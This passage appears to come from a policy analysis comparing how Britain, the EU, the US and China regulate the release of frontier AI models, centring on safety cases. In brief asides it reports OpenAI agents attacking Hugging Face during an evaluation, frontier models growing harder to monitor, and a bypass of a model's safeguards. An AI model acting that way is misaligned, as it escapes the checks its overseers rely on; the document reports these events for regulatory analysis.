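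For high-risk systems, the proposal would meet the second and third conditions of the three-part test, because a public authority would judge the systems and releasing them without its agreement would be unlawful. It is less clear whether the proposal would meet the first condition. Developers would have to take care to prevent unacceptable risks, but the committee does not specify that they must submit an argued case.

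It is also uncertain which frontier models would need approval. Most of the harms the committee describes come from particular uses, such as sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and face recognition in public places. A bill written around those uses could miss a model that helps people make biological weapons. The committee would also prohibit very powerful systems that might escape human control, so Kestrel could not be approved if it fell into that group.

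### *Guardrails for Growth*

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of MPs, published *Guardrails for Growth* on 18 November 2026. Developers had told the MPs they would not release unsafe models. The committee found that each company uses its own safety thresholds and judges for itself whether it has met them, according to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers.

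The committee lists ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, several of which concern the period before release. No law requires an independently reviewed safety assessment before a company deploys a high-risk system. No authority can insist on access to a model or halt unsafe development, and there are too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as published weights. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service already in use.

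If the proposal were law when Kestrel's developer announced a launch, and the government had designated Kestrel as high-risk, the developer would have to support with evidence its claim that the model can't help anyone build a weapon. An outside evaluator with proper access would probably notice that nobody had tried fine-tuning the model. The regulator could then delay the launch until the developer had run the missing tests.

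A duty to substantiate safety claims comes close to meeting the first condition, because it is nearly a duty to submit a safety case. But the bill would have to make the developer explain why its evidence supports its claims. Otherwise the developer could submit only test results.

The second condition depends on who judges the safety case. The committee wants ministers to decide how much risk society should accept, AISI to supply technical evidence, and the regulator to enforce the limits. The ministers' decision would fill a gap in the developers' own frameworks, which don't specify an acceptable probability of disaster. But if the regulator usually relied on a private evaluator's verdict, that firm would in practice be judging the case.

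The proposal does not meet the third condition, at least as SCL describes it. A launch would go ahead unless officials acted to delay or prohibit it. If they were busy with another model, Kestrel's developer could complete the required assessment and launch without hearing from them. The regulator would still have the power to stop a model before or after release, which is much more than any British body has now. The proposal would become an approval requirement with one extra clause saying that nobody may deploy a designated system until the regulator has accepted its assessment. The offshore regulations contain a clause like this.

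The committee did borrow another feature of the older regimes. A developer would have to reassess a model if its capabilities, safeguards or uses changed materially, much as an offshore operator must revise its safety case after a major change.

### Burnham and the Manchester compact

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, whose members chair the other Commons committees, and read from a letter AISI had sent him. Lynch and Corbett's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* reports that the letter also warned of a lack of reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. An offshore inspector who found no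 reliable evidence that a platform's fire protection was adequate could refuse to accept its safety case, whereas AISI could only write to the prime minister.

Burnham answered with four "guardrails" for the Manchester compact, the agreement he wants from the G20:

- People should be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
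- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve the public, and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

If countries turned the second and third into law, they would have publication duties and audits, much like those in the American states. None of the four gives a government the right to refuse a release.

The timetable is also slow. G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long, and AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. *Guardrails for Growth*, a report by MPs, had already asked ministers to publish their aims for the G20 presidency within three months and not to let negotiations delay safeguards at home.

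At home Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models. He also promised to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make essential services and data centres report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The bill should help a hospital after someone has used an AI model to attack it, but it places no duty on the company that released the model.

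Four days later, King Charles and representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic presented ten voluntary AI principles in London. Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, told the Associated Press that Britain has an independent voice because it isn't competing with the United States and China. A government that values that independent voice may prefer to persuade developers rather than regulate them, although ministers haven't given that as a reason.

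### What the British record supports

Of the possible explanations, unfamiliarity with safety cases fits Britain least well. Members of Parliament readily connected AI with other regulated industries, even if experience with safety cases arguably belongs to nuclear and offshore inspectors and not to the technology ministry. At the hearing in February, Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines and said that no developed country would dream of doing without a medicines regulator.

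Lack of capacity remains a plausible explanation only for the regulators that police the use of AI, some of which are plainly short of money. The latest Budget put another £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier models, but ministers have given the testers no new powers. If a lack of expertise had been holding ministers back, they could have begun with a law that gave AISI access to models and left approval for later.

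Britain gives more support to the view that approval is the wrong instrument for general-purpose software, since ministers say something close to that. It also fits the explanations that cite American pressure and Britain's limited power over foreign developers. The Guardian's report is direct evidence of American pressure, but it relies on unnamed sources. Limited power over foreign developers can't fully explain the lack of a requirement, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Parliament has not imposed even a testing duty on it.

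It is hard to tell how much lobbying mattered in Britain because the government never published a frontier AI bill, so there are no public drafts to compare with companies' letters, as there are for California's S.B. 1047. The version that ministers were reportedly preparing in late 2024 would show whether they ever considered requiring regulator approval. If they did, the correspondence around it might show who talked them out of it.

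Britain may also lack a safety case requirement for AI because no AI accident has yet led to an inquiry like Cullen's, and because AISI is still part of the department responsible for spreading the use of AI. Parliament introduced licensing for nuclear sites after the Windscale fire, and the government made offshore operators submit safety cases after Piper Alpha. Cullen's inquiry also led the government to move offshore safety regulation out of the department that wanted more oil.

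## Are political will and a large market enough? The European Union

British ministers never published a frontier AI bill, but the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The EU is therefore the better place to see what legislators do about general-purpose models once they have decided to regulate them. Developers must obey the Act to sell a model to the EU's roughly 450 million people, and its duties are binding even though most frontier developers are American. Yet none of them needs the EU's consent before releasing a model.

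### What Kestrel's developer must send, and when

Suppose Kestrel takes 10^26 operations to train and its developer wants to sell it in the EU. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes this in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) as a risk of large-scale harm, such as from a model that makes biological weapons easier to develop or escapes human control. The Commission is reviewing the threshold, according to its fact page *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

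The developer must first notify the Commission. Under Article 52, in the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the developer has two weeks to do so after Kestrel passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. If Kestrel trains at a steady rate for 100 days, it passes 10^25 operations on the tenth day. But according to Recital 112 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), developers plan their computing well in advance, so the notice may be due before training starts. The notice has to show only that Kestrel meets the threshold. The developer doesn't have to describe any safety tests, and it can keep training without an answer from the Commission.

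The developer can add an argument that Kestrel is an exception and poses no systemic risk, which the Commission can accept or reject. This is the closest the Act comes to an official ruling on whether a model is safe, but a rejection only means that Kestrel is subject to the duties for riskier models.

Article 55 lists those duties. The developer must evaluate Kestrel with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, sale or use. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The evaluation must come before Kestrel first goes on the market, but the developer's own staff can do it, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 8* (2024) notes.

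These duties are vague, so most developers follow the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Article 55 lets developers use the Code to show that they comply until official European standards exist. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Most relevant developers have signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, though Meta refused in 2025.

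The Code's safety chapter requires far more than the notification does. Before releasing Kestrel, the developer must write a Model Report, which is very nearly a safety case. The report must justify in detail why Kestrel's systemic risks are acceptable, and state how much safety margin remains and under what conditions the justification would no longer hold.

| Stage | What the developer sends the AI Office | Basis | Must it wait for a reply? |
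|---|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks of knowing that Kestrel will pass 10^25 operations | Notice that the model meets the threshold | Article 52 | No |
| Within about four weeks of the notice, and at least two weeks before release | Its safety framework, within five working days of adopting it | Code | No |
| By the day of release | The Model Report, or a short version if the full one is up to 15 working days late | Code | No |
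| After a serious incident | A first report, within two to 15 days depending on the harm | Article 55 and Code | No |

The AI Office could therefore receive the argument for Kestrel's safety on the morning of its launch, or the full version three weeks later. Its staff might well notice that the developer never tried fine-tuning the model, because the Code calls for tests that match what a capable attacker could do, but customers would already be using Kestrel by then.

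Sources differ on whether outsiders have to test the model too. CSIS points out that the Act itself does not require third-party evaluation. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Code accounts for most of the difference, because signatories promise to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or they have searched and found nobody qualified.

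### The product-law template

For many goods, the EU leaves the decision to sell with the manufacturer. Since 1985, its laws on products such as toys and machinery have mostly set general safety requirements and left the details to technical standards. If a toymaker follows an official standard, authorities presume that its toy meets the requirements. The toymaker checks the toy, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the toy.

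Riskier products, such as lifts and many medical devices, need a certificate from a "notified body" before they can be sold. Most notified bodies are private organisations that a government has designated, and the manufacturer chooses and pays one. A notified body can keep a product off the market, much as the auditor in the June 2024 text of S.B. 1047 could have. In most cases, its certificate would fail the second condition of the three-part test, because no public authority judges the product.

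The AI Act adapts this system. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they have certain uses, such as recruitment, and under Article 43 most of their providers check their own compliance. A notified body must assess some face recognition systems, and AI inside a medical device goes through the procedure for the device. The duties for general-purpose models have a similar structure, including the presumption that a developer who follows a European standard complies with the law.

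But the EU also has plenty of experience with approval. In 1965, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, the EU's predecessor banned the sale of medicines without a public authority's authorisation. New aircraft designs and genetically modified crops also need official approval. Legislators had two established models to choose from, and they based the AI Act on the one used for toys and lifts.

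When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it argued in its explanatory memorandum that self-assessment, combined with strong enforcement later, made sense for most high-risk systems because the industry was innovative, regulation was at an early stage and expertise in auditing AI was only starting to build up. In a recital to the proposal, it added that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with AI, and limited their role "at least in an initial phase". The Commission thus put the arguments about capacity and immature methods on record, but for AI systems with a defined use, because the 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models.

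### How general-purpose models entered the bill

Governments began adding general-purpose AI to the draft late in 2021. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its position on 6 December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council wanted to apply some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems and let the Commission work out the details later.

The European Parliament went further in June 2023. Its Article 28b would have required the provider of a "foundation model" (roughly, a general-purpose model) to demonstrate before release that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks, for instance with the help of independent experts. The provider would also have had to document the risks it couldn't remove and register the model in an EU database. That comes close to a legal duty to submit a safety case, but Parliament's text would not have required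 a regulator to approve the demonstration before the model went on sale.

In November 2023, with negotiations nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models. Their joint paper, which Reuters obtained, proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish information about each model and would face no sanctions at first. The three governments wrote that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology, and opposed untested norms. Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to be among the world's leaders in AI.

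Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December. The three governments failed to keep binding duties out of the law, but codes became the main way for developers to meet those duties. Three days later Emmanuel Macron, the French president, complained that Europe would be regulating things it would no longer produce or invent.

The governments' stated reasons are on record, but explaining why they held them requires more inference. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, publicly criticised the planned rules. Many observers concluded that these companies had persuaded their governments. That is plausible, and the final threshold of 10^25 operations was probably too high to cover any European model on sale at the time. But Macron's worry about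 European industry could have led him to the same position without any lobbying, and Italy had no comparable company to protect.

The Commission, the Council and Parliament had all published their positions before the paper appeared, and none had proposed that a public authority approve models. These positions don't support the claim that the three governments stopped an approval requirement. CSIS, whose contributors include Laura Caroli, an adviser on Parliament's negotiating team, says that S.B. 1047's shutdown provision went well beyond anything considered in the EU negotiations. The negotiators apparently argued over a fairly narrow range of options, from voluntary codes to binding duties of care.

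A shortage of time may have narrowed the options further. Parliament's members faced elections in June 2024, and a deal delayed past the winter might have had to wait for their successors. An approval system for models would have required a new authority, a procedure and a standard of acceptable risk, all for a technology that was missing from the original bill. This is also an inference, and it could be checked against the negotiators' working papers from late 2023.

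### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, described the second date as the end of a grace period. But the Commission wrote in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that "in one important way, nothing changes", because technical talks with developers would remain its first choice and it might use the new powers when talks fell short.

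| Power | Conditions | Known use by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | The Commission must give its purpose | Requests to model providers on 24 August, and further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November |
| Evaluate a model, with access to source code if necessary (Article 92) | The AI Office must consult the AI Board, and either lack enough information or be investigating a systemic risk | None reported |
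| Request mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The request must be "necessary and appropriate"; for mitigation, an evaluation must have raised serious and substantiated concern | None reported |
| Fine up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently, and has a right to be heard first | None reported |

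Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the August letters in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler found the AI Office very cooperative before August and now thinks it expects companies to have their documents ready.

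The summer's incidents soon gave the office something more specific to ask about. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

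"Investigating" may be too strong a word for the Commission's inquiries. Virkkunen told the Portuguese journalists in November that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations. By then the companies had answered the August letters, and the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, what kinds had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

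Virkkunen admitted that the Commission did not have complete information. Companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press, and she thought the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A developer can't report an attack it has missed, even if it has a duty to report incidents to the AI Office.

### Whether the Act covers testing

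OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, while the models involved were still unreleased. The Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Many lawyers therefore doubt that the Commission can act on the attack.

According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official has offered a compromise in which the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. The newspaper expects this broad reading to lead to legal disputes. The rule would be a strange way to prevent accidents, because a developer would learn that the law covered its test only after the test had gone wrong.

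Other parts of the law support a broader reading. Article 55 requires developers to mitigate risks from a model's development as well as its sale, and Article 52 can require notice before training begins. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that some internal use counts, for example if a company depends on the model to provide a service to others. On 1 December 2026, Virkkunen said that developers may not continue developing, marketing or using a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, according to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026).

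Her statement matches the Code, in which signatories promise to proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. So the EU has a rule against unsafe training and release, at least for companies that signed, but the developer is the first to judge whether it has broken that rule.

### How close a power to restrict comes to approval

If the AI Office thought Kestrel's tests were inadequate, the Commission would not have to prove that Kestrel can help someone build a weapon before imposing a fine, because failing to evaluate the model properly is itself a breach of Article 55. Read literally, Article 93 also requires "serious and substantiated concern" only for requests to implement mitigation measures, not for requests to restrict or withdraw a model. A court might still demand good evidence before it accepted that a withdrawal was necessary, but the Commission's power is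 stronger than one that officials can use only after they have found a danger.

The power could work like approval if developers feared it enough. Suppose that being made to withdraw Kestrel after launch would cost its developer $500 million more than fixing the problem beforehand, and that delaying the European launch until the AI Office had read the Model Report would cost $50 million. If the office's informal agreement removed the risk of withdrawal, the developer would save money on average by waiting whenever that risk was above 10 per cent. Google's delay of Bard in the EU suggests that even a regulator with no power to approve products can lead a developer to wait.

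In 2026 a developer would have little reason to put the risk that high. The Commission has never withdrawn a model, and 74 days passed between its first letters and its second set of questions. Evaluating Kestrel would take longer, because the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. The Board met on 18 November and expected to meet next in early March, though the AI Office could presumably consult the Board's members in writing. At September's rate of four frontier models a month, about 14 more would come out between those two meetings.

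The fine may also be too small to enforce a withdrawal. Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a developer withdraw a model, and Article 101 lets it fine a developer that refuses. In the earlier example of a large market, Kestrel brought in $600 million of extra profit. If its developer had a worldwide turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, so the developer would still profit by refusing. The maximum reaches $600 million only at a turnover of $20 billion. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate, so it is unclear whether the Commission could keep adding to the fine. Still, few companies would want to defy the regulator of such a large market, since they have other products to sell there.

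Under an approval requirement, Kestrel would stay off the European market during this process. That is the main practical difference, and it matters most if the developer plans to publish the model's weights.

### What the EU record supports

European governments evidently wanted to act on frontier AI in 2026. In September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Finland and Estonia asked for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and that Hungary wanted a team of security-cleared evaluators. On 1 December, Greek digital minister Dimitris Papastergiou said that governments cannot let technology companies decide how much risk societies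 can bear, according to the news site Newsit.

But they mostly asked for better checks on what developers report. Papastergiou proposed lending the AI Office computing power from Europe's public AI centres so that it could test safeguards itself. An open letter from three campaign groups, summarised by Uuk, complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. It called on the Commission to use its existing powers fully, up to fines and removal from the market. Virkkunen herself said in October that the current rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Even in Brussels, where there is political will to control AI, there has been little will to require regulators to approve models.

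Deregulation in Washington can't explain the Act's structure, because negotiators settled it in December 2023. American pressure may, however, discourage the Commission from using its powers now. Europeans were thinking about competition in 2023, but Macron and Wissing were mostly worried about falling behind and had no lead over China to protect.

Lobbying explains the outcome in the EU about as well as it does in California. It probably helped turn detailed duties into a code that developers could help shape, but it did not remove an approval requirement from any draft. The EU case also weakens the view that only jurisdictions where developers are based can act. No frontier developer has its headquarters in the EU, yet most have accepted duties that start before release, and a rule requiring approval for European sales would have relied on the same market for leverage. The dispute over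 testing shows the limit of that leverage.

The EU's experience best supports the explanations based on capacity and methods, because the Commission put both in writing in 2021. It didn't treat either problem as permanent, and two years later Parliament was willing to demand evidence of safety from developers. The EU's experience gives mixed support to the argument that approval is the wrong instrument for general-purpose software. Three of the EU's largest governments argued that the law should regulate uses instead of models. They lost, but the law still lets developers decide whether to release a model.

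Another explanation in the EU's case is that legislators tend to extend the kind of law they have already drafted. The Commission started from product law, under which manufacturers usually assess their own products, and general-purpose models were added late. Anyone who wanted regulators to approve these models would therefore have had to propose it during the last months of a negotiation that nearly failed over much milder rules. If the Commission had started from medicines law, opponents would instead have had to argue for removing an approval requirement.

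## Can a state block models without a safety case law? The United States in 2026 and China

Neither the United States nor China has made developers argue a safety case, but both governments have been able to block models. European legislators had based their AI rules on the law for toys and lifts, but in May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, suggested treating powerful new models like medicines and releasing them only once they were "proven safe". The administration didn't adopt his proposal, but in June it forced two of Anthropic's models off the market with a letter about exports. China's internet regulator has been able to keep chatbots from the public since 2023.

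### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held it back from general release. Another developer with a similar model might have released it.

By early May the White House was considering a compulsory review. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes a reported plan to give the NSA and the national cyber director first access to frontier models, so that companies would in effect need the government's sign-off. Voluntary testing was also growing. On 5 May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older agreements (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

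Hassett's comparison with drugs implied a much stricter requirement than testing, because a drug company can't sell its product until officials approve it. A similar law for AI would have met all three conditions for a regulator-approved safety case if it had also required developers to explain why their evidence showed a model was safe. Hassett offered only the comparison, so it is unclear what developers would have had to submit.

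The draft order of May was already milder. It gave the government up to 90 days with a model, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed the order, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 days.

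The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The partners usually get a model before the public does, so the public could wait longer than 30 days.

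Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, found no penalty for a developer that opts out and no power to delay or block a release. But the disclaimer covers only that section, and Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

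### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the American government, AISI and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

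At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence where the general rules might not require one. He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Others doubted that it applied, because customers use the models remotely and export rules don't control remote access. Anthropic complied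 and negotiated instead of asking a court to decide.

The concern behind the letter seems to have been much narrower than its effect. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could write the same code. If Anthropic's tests were sound, Chinese intelligence officers could already get this help from a Chinese model, though Anthropic had an interest in that result. On the day of the letter, Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass.

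Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the ...", according to S&P Global (2026), and named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials were worried about what the model could do once someone got past its safeguards, but Kessler didn't explain which risk led to the decision.

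Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June. He let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, which he could change "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. In more than 99 per cent of cases it blocked the technique Amazon had found, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with official testers, and computing power for the testers' research. These promises might make future models safer, but they are not evidence about this one. According to DW, Lutnick cited commitments by the company when he lifted the controls. It is hard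 to tell whether the better safeguard or the promises persuaded him.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but it started with a small group of partners at the government's request. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved access customer by customer.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) includes much of the evidence a safety case might use. The company judged that the model was below the "Critical" cyber level in its own framework. It had also run automated attempts to defeat the safeguards, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip. But no published rule specified how much testing would be enough or what OpenAI had to show.

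The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The preview had lasted 12 days, well within the 30 days in the June order.

OpenAI could lawfully have launched without the government's agreement. It wrote that cooperating was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, although it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks OpenAI had also taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is an inference, but it fits OpenAI's explanation quite well, because cooperating is more attractive when the alternative might be export controls.

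### The August framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. A White House official said they met the deadline, but the administration decided not to publish the framework. Companies had commented on a draft, and some saw the final version at a meeting in early August. They weren't allowed to scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). It was still unpublished around 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

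Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended the meetings. Axios reported in August that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a secure environment, limit its employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and no single office is in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

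The framework excludes open models, even though they are the ones a later order cannot withdraw. It would not cover Kestrel's release if the developer planned to publish the model's weights.

If Kestrel were closed, it might get a review, but the review might not cover the claim in its safety case. The benchmark in the June order measures cyber capabilities, but the developer's weak evidence is about biology. CAISI does test for biological risks, and its staff might notice that nobody had tried fine-tuning the model. It isn't publicly known whether they could delay the release for that reason.

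The cyber tests may need to stay secret because attackers could learn from them, but the rules can still be public. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that the government published the key lengths that triggered export controls on encryption while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish the level of computing or capability that triggers a review, the deadline and the possible outcomes.

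### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime. He argues that the steps together amount to one, because the president's officials decide what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the company may release it. He imagines officials making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. He supports a power to restrict dangerous models temporarily, as long as Congress creates it and companies can challenge restrictions in court.

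Londoño reaches a similar conclusion from a libertarian starting point. He adds that a private company raised the concern about Fable, that Anthropic got the controls lifted through private talks, and that the public learned about the concern mainly from the press. He infers that companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. But Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable, so the episode is better evidence that taking part in testing gives a company little protection.

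The administration maintains that the framework is voluntary and that the export controls responded to a security risk. Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter doesn't need the interagency review that a licence application gets. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the June order's pathway. His answer comes close to accepting the critics' description, because a developer that knows the bureau can do this has a strong reason to seek the government's agreement.

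Neither side's label fully describes the legal position. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic needed a licence to let foreign nationals use the two models, so the third condition was met for those users. Most other developers did not need anyone's consent. The arrangement is closest to a broad power to block models. The government used that power once, which made other developers more willing to wait.

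The first two conditions were not met. Anthropic had no legal duty to submit an argued case before launch, and officials assessed only one part of the models' safety, the risk that foreigners would misuse them. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had, what the criteria were for restoring access and who would decide (Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). In August five senators asked about notice, deadlines, and a company's right to present technical evidence and appeal (Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)). An ordinary licensing statute would have contained most of the answers.

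Anthropic would have had trouble appealing. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action, although a company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Export regulations also let companies appeal many of the bureau's decisions to its under secretary, but that was Kessler, who would have been reviewing his own boss's decision.

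### How filing came to work as consent in China

Loesel, of the free-market James Madison Institute, uses China to warn Americans about where this could lead. He writes that Chinese registration began as a light requirement that applied after launch, and that officials turned it into licensing by withholding approval until they were satisfied. The Chinese rules largely support his account.

The Chinese word for the registration, *bei'an*, means putting something on file. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, applied it to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. On paper, the rules required only notification. Article 24 required providers to file details of their algorithms within ten working days after launching a service. Article 25 gave officials 30 working days to record a complete application and mentioned missing material as the only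 ground for refusal.

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, proposed that companies apply for a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. The final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, omitted the word "before". Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file under the 2022 rules. A lawyer could therefore argue that a company may launch first and file within ten working days.

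Companies still wait for officials to clear their services before opening them to the public. Baidu had offered Ernie Bot to invited users since March 2023, and opened it to everyone on 31 August, when officials cleared the first group of services. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the national filing. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were themselves putting batches of questions to companies' models. An employee of one company said it had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear. The company asked others for advice and passed on the second attempt, after months.

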